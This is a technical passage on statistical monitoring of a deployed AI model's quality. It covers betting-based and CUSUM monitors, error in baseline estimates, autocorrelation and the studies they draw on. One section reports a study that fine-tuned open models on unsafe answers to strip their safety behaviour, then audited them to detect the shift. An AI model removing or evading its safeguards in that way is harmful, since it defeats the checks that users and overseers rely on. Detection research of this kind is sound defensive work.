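### Harmful and harmless shifts

The monitors described so far require a known tolerated failure rate. In practice, the model's owner often defines this rate relative to a baseline measured on a sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) address this case in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Their null hypothesis is that the model's expected loss (its risk) is at most the baseline risk plus a tolerance, so changes in the inputs are acceptable if they keep the risk within this limit.

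The monitor computes an upper confidence bound on the baseline risk from a labelled sample, and a lower confidence bound on the risk since launch. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, and betting can supply such a bound. The monitor runs a separate bet for every possible value m of the risk since launch and rules out each value whose bet reaches the threshold. A false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to be wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error probabilities, which is set to α.

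The betting version assumes that the risk stays constant after launch. When it varies, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that covers the average risk since launch. This average can react very slowly. If the assistant fails 10% of prompts for a year and 14% afterwards, the average stays within the band for another year, and an alarm during that year would count as false. To detect late changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step, as Lorden did in 1971. This guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) later recast the problem as change detection and obtained a detection delay that depends inversely on the increase in risk.

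Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their monitor on an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They used corrupted digits in batches of 50 and repeated each test 50 times. Only one corruption, which moved and distorted the digits, consistently pushed the error rate past the tolerance, although it looks the mildest to a person. In another test, they added fog to photographs and tolerated a 5-point drop in how often a model's set of candidate labels contained the right one. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images would probably have raised an alarm in the harmless cases too.

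Uncertainty about the baseline makes the monitor less sensitive. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled baseline examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 points above the measured baseline, more than the assistant's tolerance. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to settings where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

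### A tolerance on the whole distribution

A tolerance band on the mean score misses changes that leave the mean the same. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the full distributions of scores from an old and a new version of a model. Both versions answer the same randomly drawn prompts, and a scorer gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity.

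The bettor uses a small neural network, φ, which turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. Before each batch, the monitor trains φ on the earlier batches to give higher numbers to the old version's scores than to the new version's. For each prompt in the batch, it then multiplies the wealth by the betting score

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the tolerated distance between the two distributions. The distance is the largest average of φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any allowed network could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the expected factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then limits the lifetime false-alarm probability to α.

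Richter and colleagues first ran the test with ε = 0, so that any change counted. They trained three small open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on unsafe answers to remove their safety behaviour, and saved ten altered versions of each. They ran the test 48 times per version, with α = 5% and up to 2,000 prompts. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts for more distant versions.

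To measure false positives, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. With only 24 runs per model, that means at most one false alarm for each model. A test with a true false positive rate of 10% would do as well nearly a third of the time, so the proof is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment is.

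The test with a tolerance used five versions of Llama 3, each trained on a different group of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five became more toxic. The most toxic version, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version that other developers had trained to refuse less.

They chose ε by measuring distances between versions whose difference was easy to describe. Llama 3 with different sampling settings, such as a higher temperature (more random word choice), was 0.0038 from the standard version. The less restricted version was 0.076 from it. With ε = 0.0038, the test detected all five retrained versions in every run, and with the largest values of ε it detected none of them. For one version, the test raised 3 false alarms in 24 runs at two settings of ε. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% has about a 12% chance of raising three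 or more in 24 runs, so this doesn't contradict the guarantee.

In a translation test, ε was set to 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with plain prompts and Llama 3 with worked examples in its prompts. The monitor compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that translates much better, and detected the difference after 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs. The distance treats improvements and declines alike, so an owner who wants alarms only for declines would need a one-sided score.

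### What a distance of ε means

Choosing ε from reference changes gives it a practical meaning, since the owner accepts any change no larger than the effect of new sampling settings. Its numerical value is harder to interpret because, as Richter and colleagues acknowledge, their estimates of the distance are biased and depend on how much data the network has seen. For two of the altered versions, the estimate was still rising after they had used all their prompts. For the test, they averaged an estimate from a barely trained network and one from a well-trained network.

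A further problem arises with pass/fail scores, where the distance is essentially the difference between the two pass rates. A tolerated drop of 2 percentage points then corresponds to ε = 0.02, and dividing by exp(0.02) subtracts 0.02 from the bettor's log wealth on every prompt. If the pass rate falls from 90% to 86% and the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, even the best bet adds only 0.004 per prompt before this subtraction, so the wealth shrinks and the monitor will almost certainly miss the drop. The wealth would tend to grow only if the new version failed more than about 20% of prompts.

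The estimated distances are on a different scale from the true distances. The network learns to maximise the growth of the wealth, so it makes small bets when the change is small. For a drop from 90% to 88%, the estimate would be no more than about 0.002, a tenth of the true distance. If the owner sets ε to this estimate, the test can again detect a 4-point drop, but the false-alarm proof covers only changes of up to 0.2 points.

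A direct bet on failures is clearly better for the assistant's pass rate, because the tolerance is in percentage points. The distribution test is more useful for graded scores such as toxicity. It needs answers from the old version, so the owner should save these while that version is still available.

### Monitoring with few labels or none

Betting on failures requires someone to label each answer as a failure or not. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow these labels to arrive late, but not to be missing. Later methods replace most or all of the labels with a model's guesses.

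*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones. The monitor estimates the failure rate from the synthetic labels, then corrects the estimate using the examples that also have true labels, where it can measure how far the synthetic labels are off. A poor labelling model makes the corrected estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

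In a test on a small language model that answered questions, each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled examples. Harder questions arrived from step 200, and the average risk passed the limit at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when it used only the true labels. Stronger labelling models helped more, and with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450. The reduction in delay is modest. Because the method tracks the average risk since launch, it would also be slow to detect a change after a long period of good performance.

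Monitoring without any labels requires assumptions about the model that supplies the guesses. Zhang and colleagues compared their monitor with the label-free one from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which relies on assumptions about that model's error rates. As image noise gradually increased, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while the label-free one raised none during the test. The label-free monitor's assumptions are also hard to check without labels, especially after the kind of change it is meant to detect.

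For language models, the labels often come from another model acting as a judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs a cheap judge on every answer and a stronger one on a sample, and bets that the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its baseline on a scale from 0 to 1. It runs a separate bet for each topic and scoring criterion, and raises the alarm threshold to account for the number of bets. The separate bets detected a mild decline that affected only one topic, while a single bet across all topics never detected it at any of the three sampling rates tested.

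These bets treat the stronger judge as correct, so a change in the judge can look like a change in the assistant. Li therefore adds a second set of bets on a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The monitor regularly draws one of these answers at random and has the current judge score it again. The answers and the human scores never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the human and judge scores must come from the judge. The random draws also keep the expected gap constant as long as the judge stays the same, as the bets require. On the same data, a z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams without drift.

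## Estimating the baseline and what its error does to the false-alarm rate

The CUSUM chart tuned to the band edge has an ARL of 938 days at 88% only if the true baseline is 90%. In practice, the assistant's owner estimates the baseline by averaging scores from an initial stable period, and an average over a few weeks is uncertain.

Suppose this period lasts 16 days. With a daily standard deviation of 2 points, the average has a standard error of 2/√16, or 0.5 points, so about one owner in six will overestimate the baseline by half a point or more. If the average comes out at 90.5% while the true mean is 90%, the reference level is 87.5% instead of 87%. By Siegmund's formula, an assistant at the true band edge of 88% then has an ARL of only 142 days, and its chance of a false alarm within a year is 92% instead of the intended 32%. If the average comes out at 89.5%, the ARL is about 9,200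 days and the chance of a false alarm within a year is 4%.

Underestimating the baseline delays detection. With a baseline estimate of 89.5%, the chart takes 17 days on average to detect a fall to 86%, compared with 10 days for a correct baseline and 7 for an estimate of 90.5%.

With a tolerance band, false alarms stay rare despite a small error in the baseline, provided the assistant hasn't changed. If its true mean is 90%, a baseline half a point too high still leaves thousands of years between false alarms, whereas the same error cuts the ARL of the ordinary chart with k = 1 point from 938 days to 142. With the band, the error effectively changes the tolerance from 2 points to 1.5 or 2.5, which matters mainly when the assistant is near the edge of the band.

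The owner also needs to know the daily noise. A standard deviation estimated from 16 scores has a standard error of about 18%. If the estimate is 18% too low and the owner calculates the threshold from it, the ARL at the edge is about 190 days. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a textbook example in which using an estimated variance makes the true ARL differ from the stated one by two orders of magnitude. If the score is a pass rate and the prompts pass or fail independently, the owner doesn't need this estimate, because the pass rate determines the noise.

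### How long a baseline has to be

Jones, Champ and Rigdon showed how to approximate the run lengths of a CUSUM with estimated settings in *The Run Length Distribution of the CUSUM Chart with Estimated Parameters* (2004). Citing this work, *CUSUM Average Run Length* (Lombard and Hawkins, 2019) says that actual run lengths differ substantially from the stated ones unless the baseline contains many hundreds of readings.

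Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM that would have an ARL of 100 if the owner knew the mean and the noise. When they estimated both from 50 readings, the true ARL had a more than 20% chance of being below 50. Even when they estimated only the mean, from 1,000 readings, the ARL varied substantially from one baseline to the next.

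Recommended baselines have become longer over time. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) starts from the standard advice of 20 to 40 samples of about five units each. In 1993 Quesenberry raised this to about 300 readings for charts of single values, enough for a chart to behave correctly on average over all possible baselines. Later researchers asked how much charts differ between owners, and concluded that some charts need several thousand readings. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (Saleh and colleagues, 2016) calls the amounts needed for the CUSUM "impractically large".

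Which estimation error matters most depends on the type of chart. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, simulated 50,000 baselines for each setting. On Shewhart charts, which test each reading separately, the ARL depended almost entirely on the estimated noise. On CUSUM charts, error in the mean mattered too, because a chart designed to detect small changes also reacts to small errors in its baseline. For the assistant, a baseline half a point too high reduces the ARL of a single-day limit from 938 days to about 420. With the same error, the CUSUM's ARL is 142 days.

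The table shows how the ARL at the band edge depends on the length of the baseline when the daily standard deviation is known to be 2 points. The last two columns give the threshold that keeps the ARL at 938 days or more for 90% of possible baselines, and the resulting delay in detecting a fall to 86% if the estimated baseline is correct.

| Baseline | Standard error | ARL, baseline one standard error too high | ARL, baseline one standard error too low | Threshold for a 90% guarantee | Mean delay with that threshold |
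|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 0.5 points | 142 days | 9,200 days | 21 points | 21 days |
| 50 days | 0.28 points | 300 days | 3,300 days | 14.2 points | 15 days |
| 100 days | 0.2 points | 415 days | 2,300 days | 12.7 points | 13 days |
| 400 days | 0.1 points | 620 days | 1,450 days | 11.2 points | 12 days |

Few owners can wait 400 days, but they can run more prompts each day. A baseline of 50 days with 1,600 prompts a day is as precise as one of 400 days with 200 a day, if the daily scores differ only because the prompts are chosen at random. If other things also vary from day to day, such as the load on the provider's servers, only more days will average them out.

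### Raising the threshold to cover the error

If owners instead adjusted the threshold until the ARL, averaged over all possible baselines, was 938 days, most would get more false alarms. With a 16-day baseline and the original threshold of 10 points, half of all baselines give an ARL below 938 days, but the average is well over 10,000 days because a few baselines that are much too low give enormous ARLs. Reducing the average to 938 days would therefore mean lowering the threshold. Gandy and Kvaløy found the same effect in their simulations and describe this correction as going "in the wrong direction".

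They recommend a guarantee that applies to the owner's own baseline with a stated probability, such as 90%. To find the threshold, they use the bootstrap, a method that measures the error of an estimate by simulating new data from the data in hand. Applied to the assistant's band edge, it has four steps:

1. The owner estimates the mean and noise from the baseline scores and calculates the threshold that would give 938 days at the edge if these estimates were exact.
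2. A program simulates a new baseline of the same length, either from a normal distribution with the estimated mean and noise or by drawing at random, with replacement, from the actual baseline scores.
3. From the simulated baseline, the program calculates the threshold that an owner would choose and the threshold that this owner would really need. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times.
4. The owner finds the shortfall that only 10% of the simulated thresholds exceed, and adds it to the threshold from the first step.

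In Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations with normal data, the adjusted chart reached its target ARL for about 90% of baselines, and the detection delay increased only slightly. They advise working with the logarithm of the threshold, which makes the guarantee more accurate for short baselines. When the data were strongly skewed, the guarantee failed if the adjustment was simulated from a normal distribution. Resampling the observed scores worked better, especially with a baseline of 500 scores.

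For the assistant, the added delay is modest with a baseline of 50 days or more, but with a 16-day baseline it doubles the time to detection. The method suits an owner who will use one baseline for a long time or for several charts at once. It assumes independent scores. For autocorrelated data, Does and colleagues found little research on this kind of guarantee.

An owner who reports such a guarantee should include the baseline length and the probability, as *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) recommends. For example, the owner could report that the ARL at the band edge is at least 938 days with 90% probability, given a 50-day baseline. The review also warns that estimated limits can cause more early false alarms even when the ARL rises.

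### Charts that learn the baseline as they run

A self-starting CUSUM, which Hawkins introduced in 1987, needs only a few warm-up scores. It compares each new score with all the earlier ones and then adds it to the estimates. Let W be the nth score minus the average of the earlier scores, divided by their standard deviation. Lombard and Hawkins give the conversion

U = Φ⁻¹(F(W × √((n − 1)/n)))

where F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in both estimates, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal one. If the scores are independent and normal and nothing has changed, the values of U are independent and exactly standard normal. The CUSUM of these values therefore has exactly the same false-alarm rate as a chart with a known baseline.

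Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer objected in 2015 that owners with different warm-up scores will still have different ARLs. Lombard and Hawkins reply that a self-starting chart must collect fresh warm-up scores after every alarm, so each set affects only one run and the errors average out. Their reply is convincing if the owner follows this rule. The chance of a false alarm in the first year, calculated before the warm-up begins, is then exactly what it would be with a known baseline. An owner who reuses the old warm-up scores after each alarm loses this guarantee, because one unlucky set affects every run.

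Self-starting charts don't combine well with a tolerance band. Suppose the assistant falls to 86% just after a 16-day warm-up at 90%, and the owner has set k to 3 points to allow for the band. After six days at 86%, the average of all scores has fallen to 88.9%. New scores are then less than 3 points below the average, so the sum no longer tends to rise, but even a chart with a fixed baseline needs 10 days on average to detect this drop. Capizzi and Masarotto's partial remedy, described by Does and colleagues, is to wait before adding new scores to the estimates. A self-starting chart is most useful when the assistant is new, the owner wants to know about any change, and the likely changes are sudden and large.

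Change-point models also estimate the level before the change, but they don't require the size of the change to be specified. After each new score, the model in Ross's *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013) splits the stream at every possible point and uses a likelihood ratio to compare the mean and variance on either side. It raises an alarm if the largest ratio exceeds a threshold. The true mean and variance don't affect the distribution of this statistic, so the thresholds Ross calculated by simulating two million sequences apply to any normal stream. Monitoring begins after the 20th score.

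For individual passes and failures, Ross and colleagues replace the likelihood ratio with Fisher's exact test. Given the total number of failures, the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven between earlier and later prompts if the failure rate had stayed the same, and it does this without using the true failure rate. The thresholds come from simulations at a failure rate of 50%, and at other rates they produce slightly fewer false alarms than intended. At a failure rate of 10%, a monitor designed for an ARL of 500 prompts had an ARL of 529 or 589, depending on a smoothing setting.

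Both models test for any change, however small, so they suit an owner with no stable history and no tolerance band. An owner who wants a band and has to estimate the baseline can use the test by Bastian and colleagues, which accounts for the error in the baseline average.

### A limit that needs no estimate

If a contract or regulator requires a pass rate of at least 88%, the owner can set the CUSUM's reference level at 87% without measuring a baseline. As long as the owner knows the noise, the ARL at 88% is then 938 days, however short the assistant's history is. The betting-based monitor with a fixed failure limit of 12% needs neither a baseline nor an estimate of the noise.

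However, a fixed limit doesn't account for the assistant's pass rate at launch. If the true rate is 95%, the assistant can lose 7 points before leaving the acceptable range. If it is 87%, the chart will raise an alarm within weeks even though nothing has changed. A fixed limit also needs many human labels when the scorer is imperfect.

### When the decline starts before the baseline does

Every method that estimates a baseline assumes that the assistant was stable while the owner measured it. Kojadinovic and Verdier (2020) state this assumption explicitly in *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series*. Their test bounds the false-alarm probability over a fixed monitoring period and allows for autocorrelation, but it looks for changes only after the initial sample, which they assume is stationary.

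Suppose the assistant's pass rate falls steadily from 90% to 86% during a 50-day baseline period. The average is 88%, so the band edge moves to 86% and the assistant's current pass rate counts as acceptable. A longer baseline or a bootstrap can't correct this, because both deal only with random error.

Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, advise examining the baseline data before monitoring begins. In this example, the first 25 days average 89% and the last 25 average 87%. The difference is 3.5 standard errors, so even this simple comparison would reveal the decline. With a 16-day baseline and the same rate of decline, the two halves would differ by only about 0.6 points, with a standard error of 1 point, and the comparison would probably miss the decline.

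Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found a decline in accuracy that left no stable period. Three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, each took part in 30 dialogues of 100 turns. Each turn contained a report of events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and a question with an exact answer. When the models were given the whole conversation, including their own earlier replies, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell even in dialogues whose questions never became harder. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy in the easy dialogues stayed between 82% and 86% from turn 21 on.

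Şenol planned to set the detectors' thresholds on dialogues of constant difficulty. Accuracy collapsed in these dialogues too, so most detector settings could not keep false alarms on accuracy down to 5% at any threshold. A monitor that took its baseline from turns 21 to 40 would have treated 10% accuracy as normal.

The dialogues with correct summaries were a fairer test because they had no such collapse. In 18 dialogues per model, the questions became harder at set turns, which lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to the other two models. It detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 dialogues for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. This was partly because the rule averaged the last 20 turns and could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change often came at turn 34.

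A later version without this delay used turns 1 to 30 of each dialogue as its baseline. It detected 14 of the 18 changes for Llama but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues without a change. Baseline error probably contributed to these false alarms, because at an accuracy of 80%, 30 right-or-wrong answers give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, close to the smallest drops in the experiment.

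Combining six dialogues at each turn let a CUSUM detect all three patterns of change in both models. The experiment can't establish the false-alarm rate, because it had only two combined streams per model to test for false alarms, one of which produced an alarm. Both models are also older, and Şenol found that a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was too accurate on the hardest questions to include.

To detect the collapse that starts at the first turn, the owner needs a reference from outside the declining stream, such as a fixed limit or the same model's accuracy on the same questions when a correct summary replaces the history.

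## When scores are not independent over time

A CUSUM chart adds up shortfalls that persist over several days. If the scores are autocorrelated, chance alone produces such runs of low scores, and the chart raises more false alarms than its stated ARL implies, even when the owner knows the baseline exactly. Qiu, Li and Li (2019) say in *A New Process Control Chart for Monitoring Short-Range Serially Correlated Data* that serial correlation is almost universal in practice and that charts designed for independent data are unstable when it is present.

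### Where dependence comes from

Owners create some of the dependence themselves by averaging scores before charting them. Suppose the assistant's owner charts the average of the last seven days instead of each day's score. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven days, so their autocorrelation is 6/7. Their standard deviation is only 0.76 points, compared with 2 for the daily scores, but their long-run variance is still 4. A threshold based on the 0.76 will therefore produce far more false alarms than intended. Charting the daily scores is better, because the CUSUM already combines them over time.

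Reusing prompts can have a similar effect. If the owner draws a new set every Monday and uses it all week, one hard set lowers seven scores in a row. Suppose half the variance of a daily score comes from which prompts are in the set. Scores from the same week then have a correlation of 0.5, and the long-run variance is 16 instead of 4. Drawing a fresh set every day would avoid this. So would using the same 200 prompts throughout, because their difficulty would affect the baseline and the later scores equally and cancel out.

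Related prompts also make each day's score noisier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates standard errors that account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 calculated by treating every question as independent. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only about a tenth larger.

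Long conversations cause a similar problem. If the assistant's 200 daily answers come from 20 conversations of ten turns, and answers in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the daily score is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as it would be with independent answers. The standard deviation rises from 2 points to nearly 4, and the ARL at the band edge drops from 938 days to about 30. An owner will miss this if they calculate the noise from the pass rate instead of measuring it from the spread of the daily scores. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates errors that account for this grouping from a table of individual questions.

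Hosted models add noise that the owner can't see or control. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have produced the same answers every time. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. They suspect that providers process several customers' requests together, so one customer's traffic affects another's answers. This noise makes scores on successive days dependent if the conditions that cause it last, for example if traffic stays heavy all week.

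The right remedy depends on how long the dependence lasts and whether it repeats. With short-memory noise, the effect of a bad day fades within days, and the long-run variance describes the noise well. Cycles, such as slower service during working hours, repeat on a fixed schedule and average out over a full period. Slow wandering is the hardest to handle because the level can stay low for weeks and look just like a lasting change.

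Slow wandering can also be hard to notice. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) models a process as an autocorrelated level plus independent noise, and finds that the correlation can significantly affect a CUSUM's run lengths. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate wanders around its average with a standard deviation of half a point and an autocorrelation of 0.9 from one day to the next. Sampling noise hides most of the wandering, so the daily scores have an autocorrelation of only 0.05. An estimate of that autocorrelation from 50 days of scores has a standard error of 0.14, so the owner would probably not detect it. Yet the wandering more than doubles the long-run variance of the scores, from 4 to 8.75.

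### What autocorrelation does to the ARL

In the simplest model of short-memory noise, the correlation between two scores is φ if they are one day apart, φ² if two days apart, and so on. The long-run variance is then (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times the ordinary variance. For φ = 0.3 the ratio is 1.86.

Johnson and Bagshaw worked out in 1974 how dependence between scores affects the CUSUM. They approximated the running sum by a continuous random path whose spread depends on the long-run variance, as Chin and Apley (2008) explain in *Performance and Robustness of Control Charting Methods*. The owner can therefore keep Siegmund's formula and replace the standard deviation of 2 points with the square root of the long-run variance, which is 2.73 points for φ = 0.3. For the chart tuned to the band edge, the ARL at 88% falls from 938 days to 112, and the chance of a false alarm within a year rises from 32%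 to 96%.

This approximate formula overstates how much autocorrelation shortens the ARL. In simulations of a two-sided chart designed for an ARL of 10,000 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.7 reduced the ARL to 74, whereas the scaled formula gives 22. The path in the formula includes the shortfalls so far plus those expected on later days because today's score is low, which amount to φ/(1 − φ) times today's shortfall. The real sum includes only the shortfalls so far. When it reaches the threshold, the score is typically about 1.4 standard deviations low, so the path has to climb further than the formula assumes. The same thing happens in reverse when the sum resets to zero.

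The table includes a version of the formula with this correction, which also gives 74 for the simulated chart. The last column shows the delay in detecting a fall to 86% after the owner raises the threshold enough to restore the ARL to 938 days.

| φ | Long-run variance | ARL at the band edge, scaled formula | ARL at the band edge, corrected | Mean delay with a raised threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
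| 0 | 4 | 938 days | 938 days | 10 days |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 405 days | 480 days | 12 days |
| 0.2 | 6 | 202 days | 280 days | 14 days |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 112 days | 180 days | 17 days |
| 0.5 | 12 | 42 days | 100 days | 25 days |

Even an autocorrelation of 0.1, which a 50-day baseline can't distinguish from zero, roughly halves the ARL.

By contrast, when the limit applies to each single day's score, autocorrelation lengthens the ARL, as Mulder, Morris and Martin (2003) found in *Computation of the Performance of Shewhart Control Charts*. Low scores cluster, so false alarms fall close together, with longer gaps between clusters. The effect is small unless the autocorrelation is strong. To keep an ARL of 370, the limits have to move from 3 standard deviations to 2.98 at φ = 0.5, and to 2.71 at φ = 0.9. The assistant's extra alarm for any day below 80% therefore needs little or no adjustment.

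### The evidence for daily and weekly cycles

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested whether a hosted model's performance depends on the time of the query. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they sent the same physics problem to a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4o ten times every three hours, always with the same prompt and settings. The problem, about batteries and light bulbs, had four answer options, and the model earned a quarter of a point for each one it judged correctly.

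The 6,930 answers had an average score of 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and showed no overall trend (p = 0.303). Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular waves of different lengths, and found six waves that were stronger than expected by chance. Together these accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and their combined swing from lowest to highest was 0.139 on the 0-to-1 scale.

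Tschisgale and Wulff propose server load as the explanation. When demand is high, a provider may keep its service fast by shortening prompts or sending requests to a compressed model, and demand follows the working day and week. A daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends should produce waves with periods of about 21 and 28 hours. They found periods of 21.0 and 30.9 hours, and none of exactly 24. They attribute the mismatch to the limited resolution of their data.

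Chance could explain the published figures more simply. The analysis compared each of 87 wave frequencies with its own 5% significance threshold, so about four should exceed it even if the model's performance never varied, and six did. The total variance also suggests chance. Single answers have a standard deviation of 0.26, so sampling noise alone would give averages of ten a variance of about 0.0068. The strengths reported for the six waves imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so real cycles probably don't explain a fifth of it. Comparing the strongest wave with the strongest one in each of many shuffled series would be a more convincing test.

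The reported swing of 14 percentage points is seven times Δ, so moving the assistant's daily test from early morning to mid-afternoon could take the score out of the band. But the experiment used one problem and one snapshot of one provider's model. A pass rate over 200 prompts would show the cycle more clearly than a single problem does if load affected all prompts alike, but the cycles would largely cancel if different prompts had their worst hours at different times. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest comparing several providers with a model that runs on a local machine, where a cycle caused by shared servers should disappear.

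The nearest thing to a follow-up is *GardenBench* (2026), which tests many hosted models every day. From 17 to 31 August 2026, every model's scores fluctuated slightly from day to day, but none consistently improved or declined. *GardenBench* suggests that models may both improve and degrade after release, but sampling noise would also produce such fluctuations. Daily averages can't show a cycle within the day, and two weeks is too short to establish a weekly one.

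### Which guarantees survive

Unlike the ordinary CUSUM chart, the tests for relevant change allow for short-memory noise. Heinrichs's theorem requires that if one of the random influences on today's score were replaced with a fresh one, the effect on later scores would shrink at least geometrically, for example by a tenth each day. An autocorrelation of 0.9 meets this condition, so in theory the false-alarm probability still approaches 5% as data accumulate. But 50 days are far too few for it to get close to 5%, because the effect of one bad day takes about a week to halve.

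Cycles raise a different problem because the theorem assumes that the noise averages zero on every day. A regular dip on Mondays therefore counts as part of the quality curve. If the assistant's mean is 87% on Mondays and 90% on other days, the weekly average is 89.6%, but the null hypothesis is false. An alarm is then correct by the test's definition, even if the owner considers the assistant acceptable, so the owner has to decide before monitoring starts whether the band applies to each day or to the weekly average.

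Betting-based monitors don't require independence, but the chance that the next prompt fails, given all earlier results, must stay within the band. Autocorrelation can violate this condition even when the long-run mean is acceptable. If the daily pass rate has a mean of 88%, the edge of the band, and an autocorrelation of 0.3, then after a day at 84% the expected score for the next day is 86.8%, which is outside the band. With a mean at the 90% baseline, the expected score would leave the band only after a day below 83.3%, which happens about once in six years. The guarantee therefore holds almost fully at the baseline but not at the band edge.

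A weekly cycle in the failure rate can violate the condition. Suppose the assistant fails 13% of prompts from Monday to Friday and 6% at the weekend, when traffic is lighter. The weekly average is 11%, which is within the 12% limit. But with a stake of 0.189, the bettor's expected wealth grows by 46% each weekday, so $1 on Monday morning becomes $6.60 on average by Friday evening. If the owner checks the wealth every evening, the chance of an alarm at $20 is about 8% in the first week alone, which exceeds the 5% allowed for the monitor's entire lifetime.

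As with prompts in a fixed order, the owner can restore the guarantee by keeping the stake constant during each cycle and checking the wealth only when the cycle ends, if the results are otherwise independent. In this example, the weekend reduces the expected wealth to 7 cents by Sunday evening. Waiting for the end of a cycle doesn't help with slow wandering, because a low level can last for many weeks.

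### Remedies and their cost in delay

The simplest remedy for short-memory noise is to raise the CUSUM's threshold. With φ = 0.3, a threshold of about 16 points instead of 10 restores the ARL of 938 days at the band edge. The scaled formula gives 17.5 points, which is conservative. The delay in detecting a fall to 86% rises from 10 days to about 17. The weakness of this method is that the new threshold depends on an estimate of the long-run variance.

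The owner can also set the threshold by resampling the baseline scores. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* does this for scores that aren't normally distributed. Drawing single days at random would destroy any autocorrelation, so the owner should draw blocks of consecutive days and join them (the block bootstrap). Blocks of seven days preserve about 90% of the long-run variance at φ = 0.3, and about 80% at φ = 0.5. But a 50-day baseline contains only seven separate weeks, so simulated streams repeat the same few good and bad spells. For a given threshold, the delay is the same however the threshold was set.

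Another approach is to predict each score from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors, or residuals. With φ = 0.3, the prediction for today is the mean plus 0.3 times yesterday's deviation from it. If this model is correct, the residuals are independent, and the usual formulas apply. When the pass rate falls from 88% to 86%, the first residual drops by 2 points on average. From the second day on, the predictions partly follow the new level, so the average drop shrinks to 1.4 points. Chin and Apley call this forecast recovery. For the assistant, a CUSUM of the residuals takes about 16 days to detect the fall, roughly as long as with a raised threshold.

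Forecast recovery is a much bigger problem when scores are strongly autocorrelated, because at φ = 0.9 only a tenth of the drop remains in the residuals after the first day. Chin and Apley simulated residual charts with an ARL of 500, using an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent residuals the most weight and performs much like a CUSUM. The best EWMA chart took an average of 5.5 observations to detect a shift of 1.5 residual standard deviations when scores were independent, and 130 when φ was 0.9. Charts designed to detect a large first residual followed by smaller ones can do better. At φ = 0.9, one of them detected a shift of 4 standard deviations in an average of 8 observations, compared with 29 for the EWMA.

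Residual charts also depend on a good estimate of φ. If the owner underestimates it, the residuals remain positively correlated and false alarms increase. For charts tuned to small shifts at φ = 0.9, Chin and Apley calculate that an error of 0.01 in φ changes the variance of the charted statistic by about 20%. At φ = 0.3, their formula gives at most 3% for the same error. But an estimate of φ from 50 days of data has a standard error of about 0.14, which corresponds to a variance error of almost 40%. Given this sensitivity, a residual chart is hard to justify for the assistant, because it detects the drop only about a day sooner than a raised threshold does.

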